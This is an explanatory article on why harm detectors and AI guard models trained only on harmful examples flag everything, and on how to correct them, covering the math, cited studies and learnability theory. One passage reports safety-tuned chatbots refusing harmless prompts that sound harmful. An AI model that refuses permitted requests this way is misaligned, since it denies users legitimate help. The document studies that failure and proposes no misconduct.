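# Harm detectors trained only on positive examples: why they flag everything and how to correct them

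## What is a harm detector, and why might it be trained on positive examples alone?

A harm detector is a program (a classifier) that decides whether content belongs to a harmful category, such as hate speech, phishing or requests for weapons advice. Social networks run harm detectors on posts, phone companies run them on text messages, and AI companies run them on what users type into chatbots, where they are usually called "guard models". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes how a guard model inspects a request before the chatbot answers it and helps the system decide whether to allow, block, log or escalate the request.

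Developers normally train a detector on both harmful and harmless examples, but sometimes they have only harmful ones. Ordinary training on those alone never penalises the detector for flagging harmless content, so it tends to flag everything.

### A worked case: threats in chat messages

A harm detector might, for example, check chat messages for threats of violence. Someone must first define a threat, and the definition isn't obvious. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, hand-coded 30,000 posts from Reddit, the microblogging site Parler and a forum for "involuntary celibates". Under their rules, "I am going to kill you" counts as violent even if the sender lives on the other side of the world, because the message itself can do psychological harm. A news report of a shooting does not count, and neither does a vile post that doesn't threaten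 force. The coders sometimes disagreed about whether talk of "destroying" an opponent in a debate was violent.

A positive example is an item inside the category, and a negative example is an item outside it. These labels depend on the policy being applied. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's moderation model in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They point out that "I will kill you" is violence under their scheme but may be unobjectionable in fiction.

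For each message the module computes a logit, a number z with no upper or lower bound, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. The module flags every message whose score exceeds a threshold. The default is often 0.5, but an operator can set it anywhere. The formula does not guarantee that a message with a score of 0.88 has an 88% chance of being a threat.

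Now suppose the module reads 1,000 messages, of which ten are threats.

| | Threats (10) | Harmless messages (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (40) | 8 true positives | 32 false positives |
| Not flagged (960) | 2 false negatives | 958 true negatives |

Most of the vocabulary comes straight out of this table:

- Recall is the share of positives that the module flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: 32 of 990, or 3.2%.
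- Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive: 8 of 40, or 20%.
- The base rate is the share of positives in the content that the module meets in use: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.

The module's operating point consists of its recall and its false-positive rate. Raising the threshold can lower either one but cannot increase it.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). The module's F1 is 0.32. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) gives the general formula, (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), which equals F1 when β is 1. Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight and would raise the module's score to 0.5. The AUC, another common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half.

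Accuracy is close to useless here because the module gets 96.6% of its decisions right, while a module that never flagged anything would get 99%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human annotators. True negatives were so common that agreement could look excellent however the annotators labeled the rare harmful items.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Four out of five flags in the table are wrong, despite a false-positive rate of only 3.2%, because harmless messages outnumber threats 99 to 1. On a test set of 500 threats and 500 harmless messages, the same module would catch 400 threats and wrongly flag about 16 messages, so its precision would be 96% without any improvement in the module.

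A base rate of 1% is also somewhat high for some categories. Chen and colleagues found 243 violent posts in their 30,000, or 0.81%, with 1.56% on Parler and 0.12% on Reddit. (The three coders disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times the number classed as violent.) Among user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. Rates are higher for web pages. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, put the toxic share of large web collections at between 2.1% and 4.1%.

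On the 1,000 chat messages, a module that flags every message has a recall of 100%, a false-positive rate of 100%, a precision equal to the 1% base rate, and an F1 of about 0.02. On the half-and-half test set, its F1 rises to 0.67, which looks mediocre rather than broken. On a test set of threats alone, it makes no mistakes. A developer who has only positives can run only this last kind of test, because measuring the false-positive rate requires negatives. Without negatives, the developer therefore has no means of noticing the fault or preventing it.

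### Where positives-only data come from

Harmful content tends to be recorded because somebody had to act on it. Platforms that take down accounts sometimes publish what they removed. Twitter released more than 141 datasets on information operations, which are coordinated campaigns to manipulate public debate. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) notes that these datasets include every tweet the offending accounts ever sent. They don't include ordinary accounts, so Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, collected those separately for 26 campaigns, gathering over 13 million posts from 303,000 accounts. Phishing research also has archives with no legitimate examples. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, list two of them, the Nazario corpus of 11,527 phishing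 emails and a collection of more than 2,500 fraud emails.

Incident reports are a second, messier source. Phone users in Britain can forward suspicious texts to the number 7726. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) examined four months of these reports, 1.35 million in total, containing 530,555 different text messages. They classed 40.27% of the messages as scams and 35.12% as spam. The reports also included legitimate texts, such as one-time passwords that had reached the wrong phone. Treating every reported text as a scam would therefore put many non-scams in the positive set and still provide no labelled negatives. Some teams clean their reports first. For *Evaluation of Federated Learning in Phishing Email Detection* (2020), researchers took phishing emails reported by staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and removed the spam by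 hand. They took legitimate mail from other collections, including emails from the energy company Enron.

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, also produces one-sided collections. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes red-team datasets as adversarial or high-risk prompts that people craft to make models fail, which leaves little reason to include ordinary requests. The prompt filter *Reflex-Guard* (2026) was trained on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, but its developers had to take 13,000 benign ones from AlpacaEval, a separate collection of everyday requests.

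When positive examples of a category are too rare to collect, developers increasingly have a language model write them. Markov and colleagues started their self-harm data this way, by prompting GPT-3 with a template that specified the kind of self-harm to describe, the narrator and a word to include. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach at IBM for stigma, meaning text that might perpetuate discrimination against a group. The prompt asked for "subtle statements that showcase bias and stigmas", and people then labelled the output.

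The IBM work also illustrates how building a library of small detectors, one per harm, makes it easier to end up with no negative examples. When a single classifier must choose between categories, a scam message at least serves as a negative example for threats. A team that builds a threat detector separately, using only a folder of threats, lacks even those negatives. The problem is avoidable with this design. Mendu and colleagues gave their model a separate output for each of five harm categories and trained all five on safe pages too.

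The risk is probably greatest when a new category of harm turns up in a running system. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that receives a description of an emerging harm and at least 30 examples of it. Because these examples are all harmful, an automated agent generates an equal number of benign ones for training. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which has a separate yes-or-no output for each risk domain, likewise instructs its generators to pair every risky example with a superficially similar harmless one.

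Some researchers choose to use one-class classification, a set of methods for drawing a boundary around a single class. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) trained both a one-class anomaly detector and an ordinary two-class classifier on Lithuanian, Russian and English data. The two-class models did substantially better in all three languages. Unlike these one-class methods, a positives-only detector results from applying an ordinary two-class training method to a dataset that contains only one class.

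Documented cases of one-sided data are easy to find, but the teams that built two-class detectors from such data all added negatives from another source. Published work may well make this practice look more common than it is, since a team that writes up its dataset is likely to have noticed that the negatives were missing.

### Why the harmless half is missing

Harmless content makes up 99% or more of many streams, but little of it has been checked and kept. A threat leads to a complaint, a moderator's decision and perhaps a police file, while an everyday message leaves no such records.

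Paudel and Stringhini (2025) ran into this problem in *LOKI* when they built a detector for scam websites. Three existing, manually curated sources gave them 1,663 live scam sites, but earlier work provided no ready-made set of benign sites, so they had to make their own.

Privacy is another obstacle. Scam emails circulate fairly freely, but a company's ordinary emails contain names, contracts and salaries. Winokur and colleagues say real organisational email is hard to share because of privacy, operational sensitivity and institutional restrictions, so they invented a company, Nebulon, and generated its email, including legitimate messages. The difficulty of sharing real email also helps to explain why researchers keep returning to the Enron emails, which are real and public but come from one firm.

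The hardest difficulty, to my mind's eye of any dataset builder, is that "harmless" has no natural limits.

A few thousand threats may cover the category fairly well, because threats share a topic and a purpose. Non-threats include recipes, football scores, song lyrics, legal advice and jokes between friends, so any sample of them depends on where someone chose to look. Paudel and Stringhini worried that taking benign sites from popularity rankings would bias their scam-site classifier towards large, established sites, and that it might fail on small, honest shops. They found 592 of their scam sites on the review platform Trustpilot, in 292 business categories, and sampled well-reviewed sites from the same categories, which gave them 9,800 benign sites.

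Seckin and colleagues say that what makes a good control set is debatable. They chose accounts that had used the same hashtags as a campaign on the same dates, but acknowledge that a popular hashtag such as #crypto could bring in spammers running their own manipulation scheme. Generated data have a different weakness. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, many synthetic safety datasets contain too few harmless prompts that share wording with harmful ones, and guards often misclassify those prompts.

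### Three data situations

People often describe a positives-only dataset as "very imbalanced". This is misleading, because imbalance is a different problem with different remedies.

An imbalanced dataset has labels for both classes, but one class is much larger. The Wikipedia comments used in *A little goes a long way* (2020) include 478 threats and 159,093 non-threats, a ratio of about 1 to 333. A detector trained on such data tends to miss threats, the opposite of flagging everything. Nguyen and colleagues trained several models on a dataset of 915 threatening texts and 5,000 harmless ones, holding back a tenth for testing. One older method, based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), reached an accuracy of 84.6% but an F1 of 0.04. The published scores imply that it caught 2 of 93 threats and raised no false alarms. Upsampling, which here means repeating the threats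 in the training set until there are as many as harmless texts, raised its F1 to 0.39.

In another situation, a developer has confirmed positives and a pool that nobody has labelled, say 1,000 known threats and 100,000 unread chat messages. At the base rate that Chen and colleagues found, the pool would contain around 800 threats. Marking the whole pool as negative would teach the detector that those 800 are harmless. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for avoiding this. A negative set can also be similar to an unlabelled one. For example, the control accounts of Seckin and colleagues carry a negative label, but nobody checked each of them for coordinated activity.

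With positives only, the developer has just the 1,000 threats. Upsampling them doesn't help because there are still no negatives, and giving the harmless class a larger weight in training does nothing when that class is empty. However, a team with a running chat service may have more data than it thinks, because it can use the service's messages as an unlabelled pool if privacy rules allow the team to keep them.

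## Why does training on one class teach a detector to flag everything?

Training adjusts a detector's parameters, the numbers inside it that turn a message into a logit, so that a quantity called the loss goes down. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Two-class detectors normally use the cross-entropy loss, in which an example with label y (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative) and score s costs

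−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

and the loss is the average cost over the training set. The first term handles positives: a threat that scores 0.9 costs 0.11, and a threat that scores 0.1 costs 2.30. The second term does the reverse for negatives, so a soup recipe that scores 0.9 costs 2.30.

If every example is positive, y is always 1 and the second term vanishes. For n threats with scores s₁ to sₙ, this leaves

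loss = −(1/n) Σ log sᵢ

Harmless messages appear nowhere in this formula. A detector that ignores its input and always outputs 1 has a loss of 0, which is the lowest possible. (No finite logit gives a score of exactly 1, so in practice training creeps towards this minimum and never arrives.)

A perfect detector, which scores every threat 1 and everything else 0, would also have a loss of 0, so the loss doesn't strictly require a detector to flag everything. The outcome depends on whether training more easily reaches the perfect detector or one that flags everything. One-class methods break this tie by making an assumption about the missing negatives, which plain cross-entropy doesn't do. One-class SVM, for example, separates the positives from the origin, as *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman, 2022) points out.

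### The constant answer is easier to reach

Developers usually train detectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the derivative of an example's loss with respect to its logit is s − y, the detector's score minus the label. For a negative example this equals s, which is above zero, so a training step pushes the logit down. For a positive example it equals s − 1, which is below zero, so a step pushes the logit up. If the dataset contains only positives, every example pushes its logit up.

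The simplest case is a detector with one parameter, a bias b, which gives every message the logit b regardless of content. With a step size of 1, each step replaces b with b + (1 − s). Starting from zero:

| Step | Bias b | Score of every message | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

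The detector already flags every message after the first step, at the default threshold of 0.5, even though the last column looks good. Stopping the training early therefore doesn't help. Collecting more examples of threats doesn't help either, because the average push is the same for ten examples as for a million.

A similar failure has occurred in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) examined classes that a model meets in use but that are never the correct label in training. Training supplies no gradient that would raise the score of such a class on its own pixels. The model lost its ability to identify the classes whose names were least like the training names, but the training loss kept falling and so hid the failure. "Harmless" is also never the correct label in a positives-only dataset,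 so training supplies no gradient that would raise its score on harmless examples.

Weight decay, a standard way to stop parameters from growing too large, adds a penalty to the loss, for example (0.01/2)b². The bias then stops growing when the upward push from the data equals the downward pull of the penalty, 1 − s = 0.01b. This happens at b ≈ 3.36, where the score is about 0.97, so the detector still flags everything. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger lowers the score to 0.60, but no penalty can lower it below 0.5, because the penalty only pulls b towards zero, where the score is 0.5. Many training recipes also exempt the bias from weight decay. Label smoothing, which is also common, replaces the target of 1 with a value such as 0.9, and the score then settles at 0.9.

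The same calculation shows why class weights do nothing when one class is empty. Suppose the training set has P positives, each with weight p, and N negatives, each with weight q. The bias stops moving when the upward and downward pushes cancel, which gives

score = pP / (pP + qN)

For the 1,000 chat messages described earlier, equal weights give a score of 0.01, the base rate. Giving each threat a weight of 99 raises the score to 0.5. If N is zero, the score is 1 for every choice of p and q.

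The formula also gives a rough idea of how the class mix affects larger detectors, although the effect on them is much smaller because they also use the text. *TWGuard* (2026) compared several training mixes for a guard model adapted to a local language context. The false-positive rate was 0.2% with the naturally imbalanced mix, 1.7% with balanced classes, and 0.9% when the classes were balanced with augmented data. These differences are small, and all of the mixes included safe examples.

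### What a linear detector learns from threats

A detector trained only on threats learns to flag everything, even though it could in principle learn from the text of the messages what threats look like and flag only those. A linear detector is simple enough to show why.

An embedding model first turns each message into a list of numbers, x. The detector then computes

z(x) = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights and w·x, the dot product, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Both w and b start at zero. At each step, training threat xᵢ pushes b up in proportion to 1 − sᵢ, and pushes w towards xᵢ in the same proportion. Write aᵢ for the total push that threat i has given by the end of training. Every aᵢ is positive, because 1 − sᵢ is always positive. Adding up the pushes gives

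w = Σ aᵢxᵢ and b = Σ aᵢ

and therefore

z(x) = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ·x + 1)

The "+1" adds the same offset to every message's logit. The dot product xᵢ·x measures how similar the message is to threat i. So the logit is an offset plus a weighted sum of similarities to the positives, and none of the weights is negative.

Developers often scale embeddings to a length of 1, so the dot product of any two lies between −1 and 1. Each bracketed term in the sum is then at least zero, and so is the logit. Every possible message therefore scores at least 0.5, and it scores exactly 0.5 only if its embedding points in the opposite direction to that of every threat in the training set. In practice, this linear detector is certain to flag everything at the default threshold, however long it trains.

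The logit can also be written as A(1 + m·x), where A is the sum of the aᵢ and m is the weighted average of the threats. With A = 3 and some invented similarities, four messages might come out like this:

| Message | Similarity to the average threat | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about murdering a friend at chess | 0.75 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| Threat in typical wording | 0.70 | 5.10 | 0.994 |
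| Veiled threat | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.989 |
| Soup recipe | 0.40 | 4.20 | 0.985 |

A soup recipe can have a similarity as high as 0.40 because embeddings of different texts often share a common direction, which may reflect that they are all short, informal and in English. If every message has a component of 0.6 along such a direction, this contributes 0.36 to the dot product of any two messages. Training on threats then raises every message's score, including the recipe's. A two-class training set would prevent this. Each harmless example xⱼ subtracts a term cⱼ(xⱼ·x + 1), with cⱼ positive, so whatever threats and harmless messages have in common tends to cancel, leaving the differences between them.

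The scores in the table still rank messages by how closely they resemble the training threats, so messages about violence score higher than a message about soup. Resemblance includes topic, wording and format as well as harm, which is why the chess joke ranks at the top. If a language model wrote all the positive examples from one template, the ranking might partly reflect that template.

Suppose each entry of x counts one word, and of 1,000 training threats, 700 contain "you" once and 200 contain "kill" once. If each threat changes the weights by about the same amount, "you" ends up with three and a half times the weight of "kill", so "love you" could easily outscore "kill him". Harmless examples would have cancelled most of the weight on "you", since ordinary messages often contain it too. Without them, no word can have a negative weight, and even a message of only unfamiliar words receives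 the full offset.

A detector trained with some negatives may still learn the form of the positives and miss the fault in them. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) reports this in fallacy detectors. Their training data included valid material but no sound arguments that used the same patterns as the fallacies. The researchers therefore constructed valid arguments for eight fallacy types, some with the same pattern as the fallacy and some with a different one. The detectors labelled the same-pattern arguments as that fallacy 40.9 percentage points more often than the others. A threat detector trained with no negatives has even less information for distinguishing the pattern from the harm.

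### From the linear detector to neural networks

Much of this carries over to neural networks, as Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed. If training takes very small steps, the output of the finished model is approximately

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ)

Here y₀ is the model before training, and K is a measure of similarity called the path kernel. Two inputs are similar in this sense if adjusting the parameters to change the output for one also changes the output for the other. In a linear model, K is the dot product of the two inputs, plus 1 if the model has a bias, so the formula above is a special case.

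In a deep network, K can be negative, in which case training on a threat lowers some other message's score. So, unlike with the linear detector, scores aren't guaranteed to rise for every message, though they strongly tend to if the network handles most messages in similar ways. Deep networks also differ in the starting term y₀, which is noise when the initial parameters are random but may already contain a useful ranking when the network is pretrained.

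Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *HRN* (2020), trained networks with the one-class loss, −log(score) averaged over the positives, and identified two problems with it. The first is saturation. Nothing limits the growth of the logit, so the score can end up always at 1, and an item from outside the class may also get a very high logit. Saturated scores also produce ties. The second problem is feature bias. Training emphasises whichever input features have large values in the one class, whether or not they distinguish it from anything, because there is no other class for comparison. This is the same problem as with "you" and "kill". NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper treated overconfident outputs as a familiar problem but called the point about biased features "quite novel".

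To correct this, they penalised the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, which measures how sharply the logit changes when the input changes slightly. The penalty raises the size of this gradient to the 12th power, so it is mild for gentle slopes and enormous for steep ones. They also normalised each input by subtracting its mean and scaling it to a length of 1. They note that without the subtraction, inputs whose values are all positive would make all the network's parameters positive.

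They tested this on images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, with ten classes in each dataset. Each class in turn served as the only training class, and the network then had to rank test images from all ten. These are the average AUCs, where 50% is chance:

| Training method | Digits | Clothing | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class loss alone | 55.4% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| Squared loss alone | 76.7% | 72.7% | 52.7% |
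| One-class loss with gradient penalty | 80.9% | 76.1% | 55.3% |
| Weight decay in place of the gradient penalty, with normalisation | 91.4% | 90.1% | 66.7% |
| Gradient penalty and normalisation (the full HRN method) | 97.6% | 92.8% | 71.3% |

In the top row, hardly any of the ranking survived, which is worse than the linear derivation might suggest. The inputs probably explain much of this. Raw pixel values carry little information about what an image depicts, and a bright image can get a high logit just for being bright. Squared loss did better on two of the three datasets, perhaps because it normally stops raising the output once it reaches its target, whereas the logarithmic loss keeps raising it indefinitely.

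The AUC on objects rose from about 71% to 96.6% when Hu and colleagues gave their detector features from a network pretrained on other photographs. They had first removed 229 pretraining classes that resembled the test classes. The higher figure comes from their full method, not the plain loss, so it doesn't show that pretraining alone would fix a detector trained only on positives. It does suggest that ranking quality depends heavily on what the network learned beforehand.

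### When the classes collapse to one point

A network with many layers can also reach a low loss by changing its embeddings during training. According to *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021), a good embedding for one-class work should place items of the same class close together and items of different classes apart. One-class training data offers direct evidence only about the first property, and the simplest way to achieve it is to map every input to the same point.

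*Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in federated learning, where devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In its example of face or speaker recognition, each user's phone has only that user's pictures or recordings. The model places every item in an embedding space, along with one point for each class, and assigns the item to the class with the nearest point. Normal training pulls an item towards its own class point and pushes it away from the others. A phone that has neither other people's data nor their class points can only pull items towards their own class point, so the loss is smallest when all items and all class points coincide.

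This happened in their experiments. Two networks trained by pulling alone performed at chance level. They picked the right class 10.7% and 9.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, and 1.0% and 1.1% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The same networks reached between 68.0% and 92.4% when trained with both positive and negative labels.

They also prove a bound that helps explain the collapse. Let ε be the average distance between an item and its own class point, and ρ the smallest distance between any two class points. The probability of a wrong classification is at most 2ε/ρ. Training that only pulls items toward their class point makes ε small, but nothing keeps ρ from shrinking too, and once ρ reaches zero the bound no longer limits the probability of error.

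Fixing the class points at random positions, so that training couldn't move them, largely prevented the collapse on the image datasets. Accuracy rose to 92.1% for the larger CIFAR-10 network, against 92.4% with full labels. Random points in 64 dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so they are already well separated. This worked less well with more classes. On AmazonCat, which has 13,330 categories, fixed points gave 64.1%, while a method in which the server pushed the class points apart after each round reached 92.1%, the same as training with full labels.

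Fixing the class point does not stop a threat detector trained on one class from flagging everything, because the network can still send every message to that point. The system of Yu and colleagues had positives from every class, scattered over different devices, so the shared network had to send different items to different points. A team with detectors for many different harms might get a similar benefit by training them together, but this would separate threats from scams, not from harmless messages such as recipes.

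### A language model that answers "yes" or "no"

Many current harm detectors are language models that read a message and answer a question about it. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes models tuned with the prompt "Should the text be classified as {category}? Answer with 'yes' or 'no'." Such a model gives each possible next word a logit, and the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" can serve as the detector's logit z. The score is then the probability of "yes" if "yes" and "no" are the only options.

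If every training example is harmful, the correct answer is always "yes". Every example also contains the same question, so the model can fit the data perfectly by learning to answer "yes" after that question, whatever the message says. The prompt's wording then has the same effect as the bias in the one-parameter detector. The shared wording also makes all prompts similar, particularly when the message is short, so a training update that makes "yes" more likely for one example should do the same for nearly all inputs.

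No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language-model guard only on harmful examples, so the argument for language models rests on the derivation and on related cases.

The derivation allows for a fairly good outcome, in which the detector flags everything but keeps the base model's ranking. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates a tuned model's output as the base model's output plus a linear correction. Suppose the base model gives a threat a logit of 2, an angry joke −1 and a recipe −4, and that training adds 8 to each. The new logits are 10, 7 and 4, with scores of 0.99995, 0.999 and 0.98, so the detector flags all three but their order is unchanged.

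Whether this happens depends on how even the correction is. If it varies across inputs by more than the gaps between their base logits, it could change their order. The correction follows the similarities between inputs, and some evidence suggests that tuning hardly changes their pattern. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the table of similarities during tuning pointed in nearly the same direction as the one at the start, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Tuning mostly amplified features that the model already had. This makes it more plausible that a base model's knowledge of threats survives, but the correction may still be uneven.

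The push from a training example is proportional to 1 − s, where s is the model's current score for it. A blatant threat that the base model scores at 0.95 contributes a push of 0.05, while a veiled threat that it scores at 0.10 contributes 0.90, 18 times as much. At the start of training, most of the upward push therefore comes from threats that the base model scores low. The scores of harmless messages that resemble these threats will tend to rise faster than those of blatant threats, which narrows the gap the detector needs to tell them apart.

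Experiments on prompting, where the input includes a few labelled examples and the model's parameters don't change, give some support to the idea of an even shift. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 strongly favoured whichever label was most common in the prompt. With a single example, it often repeated that example's label. The paper concluded that this bias and two others typically amount to a simple shift in the model's outputs. For one prompt about the sentiment of film reviews, the model called far too many reviews positive at the default threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

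A newer case comes from diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many words over several rounds. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it gives the same label at least 70% of the time. Among 894 collapsed test conditions with four possible labels, an adjustment called batch calibration repaired 824, or 92%. It couldn't have done so if every input had received identical scores, so the scores must still have differed between inputs even though the answer rarely changed. However, this collapse had a different cause, depending mainly on which words served as labels, and a set of compass directions did especially badly.

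For changes to a model's parameters, the closest case is training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned three language models on 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 20,000 ordinary prompts paired with normal answers. The two larger models then resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest resisted 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of prompts that only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

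Lu and colleagues explain this with a similarity like the one in Domingos's formula. Training on one prompt raises the probability of refusing another roughly in proportion to how similar the two are. They measured this similarity for sets of 25 prompts and found that harmful and harmful-sounding prompts were highly similar throughout, so ordinary tuning did not separate them. These models had 20 ordinary examples for every harmful one to limit refusals. A positives-only guard would have none, so it seems reasonable to expect much more spillover, although refusing a request and labelling it are different tasks.

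*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) compared the two kinds of training more directly by training one part of a question-answering model on correct answers and another part on wrong ones. The part trained only on correct answers gave correct answers and plausible wrong ones similar likelihoods, while the part trained on wrong answers learned to separate the two sharply. Plausible wrong answers improved accuracy more than other wrong answers did.

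## Can positive examples alone ever be enough?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 threats and no other labelled messages. Many different sets of messages contain all 1,000. The smallest is the list of threats itself, and a detector built on it would be a lookup table that misses any threat with new wording. The largest is the set of all possible messages, and a detector built on that flags everything. Sets between these extremes include all messages about violence, all rude messages and all messages in English. The examples fit all of these sets perfectly, so the developer needs another assumption to pick one.

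Collecting more threats only rules out sets that are too small. If the developer labels even one message as harmless, such as a soup recipe, that rules out every set containing it, including the set of all messages.

### Gold's result

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied this problem as a game about learning languages, where a "language" is a set of strings. A teacher picks one language from a known collection and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

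*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) summarises Gold's result that no learner can always identify the right language from positive examples alone if the collection contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The teacher shows one string from the infinite language over and over until the learner guesses the language that contains only that string. The learner must eventually guess this because it might be the answer. The teacher then adds a second string from the infinite language, waits until the learner guesses the language with just those two, and continues in the same way. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that can identify every finite language therefore fails on the infinite one.

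Some collections of languages can be learned from positive examples alone. Dana Angluin found the exact condition in 1980. As *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) explains, each language needs a finite "tell-tale" set of strings, and no other language in the collection may contain that whole set and also fit strictly inside the first language. Even the regular languages, which simple pattern-matching programs can recognise, fail this condition as a collection. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Angluin had earlier shown that the pattern languages, a useful class, meet it.

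The multiples of a whole number are a simpler example. Suppose the collection consists of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the teacher picks the multiples of 6. The multiples of 1, 2 and 3 also contain every number the teacher will show, so the learner can never rule them out. But 6 eventually appears, and no smaller number does. A learner that always guesses "multiples of the smallest number so far" will eventually guess correctly and never have to change its guess. It succeeds because it prefers the smallest set that fits, and because the collection is structured so that this preference works.

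### Checking for false positives without negatives

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied Gold's game to false statements by language models. In their version, K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements a language model can produce. A learner sees the members of K one at a time, can check whether any statement belongs to G, and must eventually decide correctly whether G contains anything outside K.

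They prove that a learner can do this for a collection of possible Ks if and only if it can identify the languages in that collection in Gold's sense. One direction is easy, since a learner that knows K can go through all statements in order and look for one that is in G but not in K. The other direction uses a hallucination detector to identify K. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks some member of K. This leaves the candidates that are too large, and the detector exposes those, because a model that produced everything in such a candidate would be hallucinating. (Karbasi and colleagues also give the multiples as a collection for which detection is impossible. This looks like a slip, since the smallest-number rule identifies them, but it doesn't affect the proofs.)

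The result applies to harm detectors if K is the set of threats and G is the set of messages a detector flags. A false positive is then a message in G but not in K. So, unless the possible definitions of a threat form one of Gold's learnable collections, no procedure that sees only threats can reliably determine whether a detector ever flags a harmless message. This formalizes the developer's problem of having no negatives to test on.

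Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible with labelled negatives for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The method checks whether G contains any known negative and reports a fault if it does. For a harm detector, this is the ordinary test of running it on harmless messages and counting how many it flags.

These theorems require an exact answer, so a detector with one false positive in a billion messages counts as faulty. They allow the learner any finite time to reach that answer, and don't require any sign that it has done so. The negative examples in the positive result are also far more complete than any real dataset, because every possible item eventually appears with a correct label. In practice, a threat detector doesn't have to be exact, and one with a false-positive rate of 0.1% might be very useful. Theorists have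 also studied looser goals. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* mentions a 1974 variant by Wharton in which the learner may deviate slightly from the target. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a learner needs, and whether it could at least detect when hallucinations exceed some share of the output.

The theorems therefore don't rule out a useful detector trained only on positive examples, but they show that its success depends on the assumptions about which categories are possible.

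Producing new members of a language is much easier than finding its limits. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce new members of the target language from positive examples alone. *Why Code, Why Now* explains that this is possible because a generator only has to stay inside some safe part of the language. This may be why a language model can write hundreds of convincing threats from a few examples, even though the new threats give a detector no more information about the boundary between threats and other text.

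### The one-class SVM

One-class methods make the missing assumption explicit. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, described the method now known as the one-class SVM. Its aim is to find a "simple" region such that a new item from the training class falls outside it with at most a chosen probability, ν. The method minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

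subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the n training examples. Here φ converts an example into a list of numbers, and w gives a direction. An item belongs to the class if w·φ(x) is at least ρ. The boundary lies at a distance of ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, and this distance is the margin. The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin towards the examples. Each ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the boundary, and a small ν makes falling short expensive. With 1,000 threats and ν = 0.05, at most 50 threats end up outside.

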